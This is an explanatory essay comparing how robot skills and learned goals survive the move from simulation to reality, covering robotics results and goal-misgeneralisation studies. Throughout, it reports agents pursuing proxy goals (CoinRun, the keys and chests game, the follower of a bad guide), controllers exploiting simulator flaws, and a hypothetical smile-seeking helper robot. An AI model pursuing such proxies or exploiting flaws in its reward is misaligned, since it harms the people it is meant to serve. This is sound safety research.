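# Whether skills transfer from simulation to reality more robustly than learned goals

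## What it means for a skill or a goal to survive the move out of a simulation

Developers often train an AI in a simulation, a computer model of some part of the world, before they let it act in reality. Practice in a simulation is cheap and fast, and nothing real breaks. Roboticists call the later move into reality "transfer". An agent (any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) brings to this move both its skills, meaning its ability to bring outcomes about, and its learned goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour in fact steers towards. Researchers in AI safety disagree about which survives transfer better. Some hold that experience in reality corrects faulty skills but not faulty goals. Others hold that values, an agent's lasting goals, are easier to learn than skills and so more likely to survive, or that skills and values depend on the same internal representations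 and so transfer together.

Suppose a company trains a two-armed household robot in a simulated home, intending it to help the simulated person who lives there. That person smiles whenever the robot has been useful, and never otherwise. The company then installs the robot in a real flat. If the robot misjudges its grip on a wet cup and drops it, that is a skill failure. Alternatively, it might handle the crockery well but leave the washing-up and spend the morning telling jokes and handing out biscuits, because training left it pursuing smiles. That is a goal failure, since the robot's skills still work but it uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

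Both halves of the story reflect how simulators work. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces failed grasps to simplified contact physics. Real materials deform under pressure and their friction changes with speed, but simulators use point contacts and rough friction formulas to reduce computation. Simulated people are even cruder, typically with preset movements and a few basic reactions, and a robot can learn to exploit any errors in how they behave. One such error would be a simulated person who smiles exactly when someone has helped them.

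### Rewards, policies and the reality gap

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions and receives rewards. The designers write a formula, the reward function, which turns what has just happened into a number. The agent's policy is the rule that leads from what it has observed to what it does next, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to raise the expected total of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

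Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. A conventional robot usually stops using the reward function when training ends. In the flat, it runs the policy, with whatever goal the policy has come to embody.

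A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent meets and those it was trained on. New furniture would be a small shift. Moving from simulation to reality is a large one, and its size depends on the reality gap, the differences between the simulator and the world that make a trained agent behave differently. Aljalbout and colleagues locate this gap mainly in dynamics (what follows from an action) and perception (what the sensors report). They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected reward in the simulator and in reality, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is wrong in many ways, provided the policy tolerates the errors. Simulators cannot imitate the world exactly and, on their account, do not need to.

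The performance gap is a good measure for engineers but a poor one for the dispute about goals, because it uses the designers' reward function in both simulation and reality. A helper that drops cups scores badly in the real kitchen, and so does one that tries to collect smiles while the dishes pile up. Someone has to watch the helper to find out whether the failure lies in its skills or its goal.

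### How competence and aim come apart

Skills and goals are easiest to tell apart in an agent that plans. Suppose the helper's world model predicts the results of several possible actions, a scoring component rates each result, and the helper takes the highest-rated action. The predictions can be wrong about wet china even though the scoring is exactly what the designers wanted, or they can be accurate to the millimetre while the scoring component rates smiles instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction, in which capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the environment's dynamics and goals to the reward function.

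They use "goal misgeneralisation", a term from Shah and colleagues, for when an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues an unintended goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, defines it as follows. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ a rival. The agent acts like a maximiser of $R'$ both in training and afterwards, but a maximiser of $R$ would act the same way only in training. For the helper, $R$ is help and $R'$ is smiles, and in the simulated home the same behaviour maximises both.

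A definition of this kind must distinguish a wrong goal from no goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour $\tau$. The first is that an agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second is that a device is following a rule that optimises nothing. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when the intended reward is low and the first explanation makes the behaviour more probable on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A helper that turns circles in a corner is a device, but one that crosses two rooms, opens the biscuit tin and takes it to the one guest who is not smiling is hard to describe without mentioning a goal.

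*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) adds the condition that, in the new setting, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. For example, if real crockery is too heavy for the helper's arms and the helper entertains the household instead, its goal has misgeneralised under Langosco and colleagues' definition but not under Shah and colleagues'.

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for a result like the smile-seeking version. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that coincides with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. These conditions are weak, since most complex environments are full of proxies, and they do not determine which goal the agent learns. That depends on the biases of the learning method, which tends to favour a proxy with simpler features or more frequent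 rewards. A smile is a visible shape that appears many times a day, whereas improvements in a person's wellbeing are harder to see and take longer to appear. Every simulated episode that rewards helping also rewards smiles just as much, so more training in the same home provides no evidence to distinguish the two goals.

The two failures also call for different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) discusses a planning agent whose scoring component is systematically biased. A better world model would probably make the agent more competent but could worsen the goal failure, because the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong thing. For example, a smile-seeking agent that tells bad jokes might learn which medicines make people cheerful as it became more skilled.

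The distinction between skill and goal is not always this clear. Many policies are a single network that runs from camera image to motor command, with no separate scoring component to inspect. For these policies, "goal" is a description of behaviour. Perception also makes failures hard to classify. If the helper walks past someone who is quietly in pain, it may not be aiming to relieve them, or it may not recognise pain in a face unlike the simulated one. Langosco and colleagues' opening example, a game character that runs past a coin it was meant to collect, has the same ambiguity, since they allow that the agent might not recognise the coin in its new place.

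### Brain-like agents, and the evidence that stands in for them

The question is especially relevant to brain-like agents, a hypothetical kind of AI. Steve Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026) divides the human brain into two systems. The learning system makes up more than nine tenths of the brain's volume and starts out knowing nothing useful. The smaller built-in system, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends it rewards for things like eating when hungry. A brain-like agent would have the same two systems, but programmers would write the built-in one and could choose any reward. This innate reward would keep operating in the real flat just as it had in the simulated one. The agent would also keep learning, with no division between training and use, so after a year with a family the helper would be somewhat different from the one the company delivered.

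Nobody has built a brain-like agent. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes the brain's learning algorithm as not yet invented. The evidence therefore comes from three imperfect substitutes. Robots move from the simulator to the physical world, but their engineers mostly measure whether a skill works, on tasks that leave little room for a rival goal. Experiments with game-playing agents can show a skill transferring without the intended goal, but the "new world" is another version of the same game. Language models have learned an enormous amount about what people care about, but largely by imitating human text, which is nothing like learning from a lifetime of innate rewards. Byrnes thinks this difference is so deep that success in getting language models to follow instructions sensibly cannot be extrapolated to brain-like agents at all. That may be too strong,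 but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one result.

### Three readings of "more robustly"

The claim that skills transfer "more robustly" than goals, or the reverse, can mean at least three things. It can mean that one holds up across a wider range of situations than the other, that it is more likely to recover after failing, or that it takes less training to instill in the agent.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the helper works in a hundred real homes. Its grip fails in thirty of them, where the cups are wet or oddly shaped. Seeking smiles leads it to act differently from a true helper in only five, including one where the household is in mourning and another where a diabetic child smiles at every biscuit. The learned goal therefore produces the same behavior as the intended one in ninety-five homes, while the grip works in seventy. Judged by breadth, the goal has transferred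 better than the skill, even though it is the wrong goal.

Now return after three months, and suppose that the helper has gone on learning. A dropped cup contradicts what the world model predicted, and the agent can learn from the contradiction, so the thirty homes have shrunk to a handful. The five are still five, or perhaps eight, because the helper has got better at producing smiles. It obtained what it was steering towards, and on the argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values, nothing in the kitchen counts as an error. Judged by recovery, the skill wins easily. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, rests much of its case here: slightly broken capabilities tend to correct themselves as an agent pursues its aims, and slightly broken alignment by default does not. (Alignment is the match between the learned goals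 and the intended ones.)

A helper whose policy no longer changes is unlikely to recover from either failure, so the recovery reading matters most for agents that keep learning. People can also supply the missing correction. The bereaved family may complain, and the company may retrain the helper. How well goals recover would then depend on who notices the failure and whether the retraining changes the right part of the agent.

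A goal can still be easier to instil than a skill. Learning to carry a full tray upstairs might take millions of simulated attempts, while a component that distinguishes a helped person from a neglected one might need only a few thousand labelled examples. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues largely from this asymmetry that alignment should generalise further and more robustly than capabilities, because judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about. This inference needs a further step, because the helper also learned to pursue smiles very easily, and ease of learning does not settle how something behaves after a shift.

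Some of the disagreement comes from switching between these readings. Nate Soares (2022) claims in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and Millidge later claimed the reverse in nearly the same words. Soares predicts that when an AI's skills suddenly extend far beyond its training, its alignment will not extend with them, which is a claim about breadth under an extreme shift. It is quite possible that values take less training than skills and also stay wrong if they are learned slightly wrong.

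Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, a review of this debate, traces the disagreement to whether the AI is robustly motivated to be helpful in the first place. Optimists argue that if it is, the motivation can guide it in a very wide variety of situations, including ones where it has no idea what to do. Byrnes gives the example that he does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Similarly, a helper that really aimed at people's welfare would rate a flooded kitchen as bad before it had learned to turn off a stopcock. This is a good argument that goals can reach further than skills, but it assumes the robust motivation that pessimists question.

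### Knowing a value and holding it

Suppose someone asks the helper what the grieving household needs. It correctly answers that they would like tea, quiet and somebody to do the washing-up, then goes in and tells a joke. This is consistent, because knowing what people value is part of the helper's world model, and therefore of its skill, while holding those values means being moved by them, which depends on its learned goals. Even a smile-seeker can use the knowledge to predict who will smile and who will complain.

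Byrnes finds the same split in people. High-functioning sociopaths can correctly answer quiz questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers do not motivate them. Soares applies the point to AI and says in advance that a model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. The Goodfire essay agrees that the main obstacle is not AIs ending up confused about what their supervisors want.

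Millidge is less careful here. The essay draws a conclusion about alignment from the observation that language models understand human values fairly well, and it ends by calling it increasingly unlikely that AI systems will be unable to understand our values. Soares could accept that claim without changing any of his views. Understanding still matters, because an agent can hardly aim to help without some representation of help. Millidge also thinks that if an agent plans with a world model, making it plan for a specified value is trivial. If that is right, designers could connect the helper's concept of help to its scoring component, which would remove most of the difference between knowing a value and holding it. Millidge is much less sure about agents that mix planning with learned habits, as humans do, and admits to not fully understanding how values get into them.

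The company can test the helper's knowledge by asking it questions about right and wrong. To test its goal, the company has to put it in a home where helping people and getting smiles require different actions, and watch which one it pursues.

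## How robots' skills came to work outside the simulator, from 1995

Roboticists have studied how skills transfer from simulation to real robots since the early 1990s, and at first they expected failure. In 1992, Rodney Brooks warned of a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real sensors give fuzzy readings at best and often completely wrong ones, and that the physics of a moving robot is very hard to simulate. Early attempts mostly supported his warning. One group evolved controllers on a crude computer model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently from the model.

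### Controllers that exploited the simulator

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a more careful simulator would do better. Their robot, the Khepera, was a two-wheeled cylinder less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real robot's sensors and motors behaved and fitted the simulator's equations to the measurements. A genetic algorithm then bred small neural networks to control the simulated robot. It started from 64 random networks, scored their behaviour, and let the better ones reproduce with small random changes.

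The experiment varied the noise, or random error, in the simulated sensors and motors. The team tested no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, and double that amount, with five runs at each level for avoiding obstacles and five for driving towards a lamp. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Realistic noise had the highest average mark in both tasks. For obstacle avoidance, the averages were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For the lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The marks were subjective and the samples were small.

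Two of the failures show why. One network, evolved without noise, turned exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept the simulated robot circling the room indefinitely and earned a good score. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit and ran into things, because the network ignored the sensors on one side. The other network, evolved with double noise, used two sensors to steer towards the lamp. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels, but in the simulator noise regularly raised both readings at once and sent the robot forward. With only the real amount of noise, the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its mark of 2 was the lowest of all thirty runs.

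Both networks had skills that depended on conditions in the simulator that did not hold in the real world. Selection favored exploiting such conditions because doing so raised the score. The double-noise case also shows that making a simulator harder is not enough to make skills transfer, since a network can come to depend on the added difficulty.

Jakobi and colleagues also described how Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had earlier evolved behaviour for the same robot. It transferred badly until they continued the evolution on the real machine for a few generations. So by 1995 engineers could already deal with the reality gap either by preparing the controller for it in the simulator or by correcting the controller with experience from the real world.

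### Preparing in advance: domain randomisation

A policy trained in one simulator can rely on anything that is always true there. Domain randomisation removes most of these regularities by training across many randomly varied simulators, so that the real world looks like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested this on a network that located an object on a table from a single camera image. They did not try to make the training images realistic. For each image, they randomised the lighting, moved the camera slightly and placed up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. They also covered the table, floor and objects in random colours, gradients and chequered patterns.

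On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A real robot using its estimates picked the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures, and when the team left irrelevant objects out of training, the average error in real clutter rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Only the vision system had to transfer from simulation in this experiment, because ordinary planning software moved the arm.

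OpenAI then applied the method to movement. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block or reached fifty. They randomized the physical conditions for each simulated attempt. The masses of the block and the hand's parts ranged from half to one and a half times their usual values, friction varied by up to 30%, and the direction and strength of gravity shifted slightly. They also added delays, small random shoves, and tracking markers that sometimes froze, to stand in for effects their simulator left out.

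The median result was the full fifty rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where single trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without any randomisation had a median of 0 on the real hand, and one trained without variation in the physics had a median of 2. But full randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to learn to turn the block from about 3 years to about 100.

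Memory also mattered. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, so it could use its first few seconds with a block to infer that block's properties. After five seconds, Andrychowicz and colleagues could correctly tell 80% of the time, from the network's internal state, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy without memory reached a median of only about 3 rotations on the real hand.

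A year later Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of what to vary and by how much. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. It repeatedly picks one quantity, such as the size of the cube, sets it to the edge of its current range, and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and shrinks if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

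The team first compared the automatic ranges with hand-picked ones on the old block task, giving both policies the same network and nearly fourteen days of training. In simulation they did about equally well, averaging 42.5 rotations with the hand-picked ranges and 40.5 with the automatic ones. On the real hand, the hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 rotations and the automatic ones 13.3, so a score in simulation can be a very poor guide to performance in reality. The team also retested the 2018 policy on the real hand. After a year of modifications to the hand, the policy's average had fallen from 18.8 rotations to 4.0.

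The next task was to solve a Rubik's cube with one hand. Existing software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out. Each version of the policy had ten trials on a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations, with 17 flips of the whole cube in between. Completing half the sequence is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations.

| Training | Average moves completed | Success at 15 face rotations | Success at 26 face rotations |
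|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months, larger scale | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest variation | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, reading the faces by camera | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position. The 20% for the hardest case is two trials out of ten, so the exact figure means little, but the rise with wider variation fits the results on the block. The contrast was starkest for the vision network, which, when trained without randomisation, misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and almost 129 degrees in reality. Randomisation raised the simulated error to 6.5 degrees and cut the real-world error to 7.8 degrees.

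Akkaya and colleagues also found that the policy kept adapting as it ran. In simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds each. When the team wiped the network's memory partway through, flips slowed down, then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped, then gradually declined. The network's connections never changed during these trials. Training across so many simulators had produced a policy that could identify its current environment from the results of its own movements.

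### Correcting the robot after the move

Randomisation alone tends to make robots overcautious, since a policy that has to handle ice and gravel in the same way will move too carefully on concrete. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation) by giving a 12 kg four-legged robot a separate component that estimates the conditions underfoot.

Training had two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the walking policy received 17 numbers that only a simulator can provide, describing things like friction, load and motor strength. An encoder compressed these into 8 numbers, and the policy learned to adjust its gait to them. In the second phase, an adaptation module learned to estimate the same 8 numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on mud than on concrete. During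 this phase, the robot walked using the module's own poor estimates, so the training included plenty of stumbling.

On the real robot, with no further training, the module updated its estimate ten times a second and the policy chose movements a hundred times a second. The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing in any trial. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials and across piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although its training in simulation had included no stairs or sinking ground. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of real walking to adapt.

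Drone racing calls for more precision, and engineers there used data from real flights to correct the simulator. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies through a course of seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. The team trained a first policy in simulation, then flew it round the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds of flight, while external cameras recorded the drone's actual position. They used this data to model two kinds of error: errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and motion, and accelerations that the simulated physics did not predict. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps, after the original 100 million.

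Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. In separate simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, including a policy trained with domain randomisation. All three alternatives could fly the course under idealised conditions, but none completed a lap once the physics or the sensing became realistic. Swift had an advantage in those tests because its training had drawn on real data. The alternatives improved when the team gave them the same model of sensing errors, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably. Its skill was also narrow, since it had no training in recovering from a crash and a change in the lighting could make its vision fail.

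Neither robot learned by trial and error in the real world. The walking robot revised an estimate while its policy stayed fixed, and Swift's policy changed only between flights, inside an improved simulator. These results are therefore weak evidence about brain-like agents, which would keep learning in the real world. But they do show that a small amount of real experience can repair a skill effectively. Half a second was enough for a change of ground, and 50 seconds was enough for a race track.

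### Where transfer stands in 2025 and 2026

Thirty years after the Khepera experiments, engineers have many methods for transferring skills. Aljalbout and colleagues sort them into those that reduce the reality gap, for instance by measuring a real robot's friction and copying it into the simulator, and those that make the policy tolerate the gap. They consider transfer a very successful approach but think it unclear whether simulation will remain a major tool in robotics. Some older methods are still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), for example, uses the automatic widening of randomization ranges that OpenAI introduced in 2019 to train a simulated hand to turn a cube.

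The most ambitious current work is on humanoid robots that walk to an object and handle it. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid trained without real-world data used cameras on its head and wrist to reach a target in unfamiliar surroundings and grasp it in 73.3% of attempts. The humanoid in *SUGAR* (2026) also learned its movements purely in simulation. It succeeded in 6 to 9 of 10 attempts at each of six tasks, such as carrying a box and sitting down on a chair, though it had help from a motion-capture system.

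Training in simulation can even work better than training on real demonstrations. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares a humanoid policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with one trained on 100 real ones. In 100 real-world trials, many with altered starting positions or surroundings, the policy trained in simulation succeeded 69 times and the other 23 times. The first policy had eight times as many demonstrations, but much of simulation's appeal is that additional demonstrations are easy to produce.

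These skills are still fragile in ways that a simulator may not reveal. Replacing the component that interprets camera images in *FetchMan* lowered success in simulation from 67% to 42%. With the replacement, the real robot never walked to an object and picked it up. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking for this with a correlation coefficient, which compares the scores of several policies in simulation with their scores in reality. If the correlation is close to zero, engineers can learn almost nothing about real performance from progress in the simulator.

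Skills do not transfer well by default, but they can after a lot of engineering. A success rate of around 70% would still be poor for a household robot, which might have to fetch things dozens of times a day.

### How much a simulator's errors can cost

The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, bounds the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality, given the size of the simulator's errors. Let $\pi$ be a policy, with a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$ at each step. Let $P(s'|s,a)$ be the real probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat{P}(s'|s,a)$ be the same probability in the simulator.

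The lemma measures the difference between the two by total variation, the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. If the simulator gives a cup a 3% chance of slipping and the real chance is 4%, and they agree on everything else, the total variation is 0.01. Suppose that it is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Then the policy's values in the two worlds, $V$ and $\hat{V}$, satisfy

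$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

The proof looks one step ahead. The reward for the current step is the same in both worlds, so any difference comes from what happens next, and there are two ways for it to arise. The simulator may send the agent to the wrong next state, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The most this can cost is the whole range of possible values, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Or the next state is right and the two worlds diverge later on. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference in value from any starting state, then

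$$\Delta \le \gamma\left(\varepsilon\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \Delta\right)$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version with a constant twice as large, but it needs only the average error over the situations that the policy meets in the simulator, which is easier to satisfy than a limit on every error.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.1^2 = 0.9$. The highest possible value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so errors of one percentage point per step can lower the value by at most 9% of that maximum. The loss comes close to this bound if the simulated agent earns 1 at every step forever, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a hole, after which it earns nothing. The simulated value is then 10 and the real one about 9.17, a loss of 0.83.

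The guarantee weakens quickly for agents that look further ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same formula allows a loss of 99 out of a possible 100, although the agent that may fall into a hole would actually lose about 50. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original bound is too pessimistic when errors are large or the agent looks far ahead, and proved a version that cannot be improved. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further progress has to come from training simulators differently, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

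The lemma, like the performance gap, uses the same reward function in simulation and reality. It holds for any reward function, whether or not the designers chose the right one. If the household robot's designers reward smiles, and the simulator is accurate enough, the lemma implies that the robot will get nearly as many smiles in the real flat as in the simulated one.

They could put real helpfulness into the formula instead, if they could write it down. The bound would then protect what they care about, but only if the simulator were accurate about everything that helpfulness depends on. The simulated person in that example never smiled at a joke, though real people often do. The error for telling a joke is therefore far above 0.01, so the lemma guarantees very little about the one action on which the two goals differ.

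### Who decided what counted as success

Engineers, rather than the physical world, defined success for every robot in this history. The score for obstacle avoidance in the Khepera experiments rewarded driving fast and fairly straight. It had no term for obstacles, because Jakobi and colleagues found that a robot in a cluttered arena had to avoid them to keep up its speed. OpenAI rewarded its robot hand for reducing the angle between the block's orientation and the requested one, adding 5 for reaching the target and subtracting 20 for dropping the block.

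Researchers also had to notice when a measure was wrong. The walking robot's reward had ten terms. One rewarded moving forward, and most of the others penalised wasted effort, jerky movement and slipping feet. With these penalties at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still. Kumar and colleagues started again with very small penalties and raised them gradually, and the robot learned to walk. Standing still had been a competent response to the original rewards, so recognising it as a failure depended on knowing that the robot was meant to walk.

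Real-world experience did not provide this kind of judgement. Outdoors, the walking robot received information about the ground but no rewards. Swift's developers used 50 seconds of flight data to correct the simulator's physics and sensing, but left the reward formula unchanged. The formula rewarded progress towards the next gate, keeping the gate in view and smooth control, and penalised hitting a gate or leaving the course, but it had no term for an opponent. Swift lost ten races to the human pilots, four of them because it collided with the other drone. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it always flew for the fastest expected time, which could mean taking too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. The reward itself left out the contest, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation, but no amount of flight data of that kind would have added the contest to the reward.

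Engineers have begun to treat differences in rewards and success criteria as part of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often use information a real robot can't get, such as the exact moment of a collision, so the reward itself may differ between simulation and reality. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "objective gap" for cases where success in the simulator is not success in reality. In its example, a robot pushes a part into a fixture to the correct depth, which counts as a success in the simulator even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Because the robot's reward doesn't register this failure, the recommended remedy is to compare the simulator's successes with physical results, then redefine success and relabel the training data.

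## Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 a group of AI safety researchers moved the reward in simple video games, leaving the physics unchanged, to find out what their agents had learned to pursue. Roboticists had done roughly the opposite, changing the physics and keeping the task the same. Langosco and colleagues published the results of the video game experiments at a machine learning conference in 2022. Their first example, an agent that runs past a coin, is still the usual illustration of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the problem.

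### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies. It earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels, with only the screen image as input. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent would earn the same points whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

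The team then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. A skill failure meant the agent died or got stuck, which they measured on levels like those in training. A goal failure meant it missed a moved coin but still reached the end of the level. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so they also calculated how often it would hit an invisible one. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score.

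Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition, which is based on whether behaviour looks more like an agent pursuing a reward or a device following a rule. They generated paths across a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The definition can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

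### Corners, colours and keys

In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner sometimes failed. The mouse kept relying on location until this region was quite large. A proxy goal can therefore survive training even if pursuing it sometimes fails.

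In another maze, where the target had no fixed location, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training indicated which.

The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It pursued keys for their own sake, and occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

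### Two parts of one agent with different goals

The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its movements, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

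Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned the critic's goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall, where the critic's value estimates were highest. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic assigned high value to being at the wall and the actor moved right, both regardless of the coin. Anyone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Even if the critic had learned the intended goal, the actor could still have learned a different one from it.

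The case is also less clear-cut than it looks in the videos, because the agent may not have been able to recognise the coin at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which sounds more like a gap in perception than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues would probably still count it as a wrong goal. They call a system capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with starting from scratch, and this agent already knew how to run and jump.

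### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues' most striking example was an agent that another group had built to learn by watching others. It had to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in a hidden order, receiving a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

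Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to the wrong spheres. The agent skilfully followed it around, collecting repeated penalties, and ended with a large negative score, far worse than that of an agent that moved at random. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down. It then got stuck near the edge of the map, a skill failure that lost few points because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores about zero in this game.

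The agent's observations included its latest reward, so it had all the information it needed to notice the problem. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that it should stop following when penalized. The penalties also no longer changed the network, so they did not correct the agent.

### The agent that cut down its forest

An agent can face a distribution shift just by running for longer than it did in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and did not make this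 mistake.

The tree-cutting agent is more relevant to brain-like agents because it never stopped learning. It lived in a grid of 10 by 10 squares with up to ten trees and earned 1 point for each tree it cut down. At each step, with $n$ trees standing, a new one appeared with probability

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This probability is about 29% per step with nine trees left and about 9% with one, but it falls to one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave some trees standing.

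At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut down a tree. For a long time, getting better at cutting always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "cut sustainably" and "cut as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world in which it was learning, and its reward fell to nearly zero. The reward stayed low for a long time because a single bare world would need a million steps, on average, to grow a new tree.

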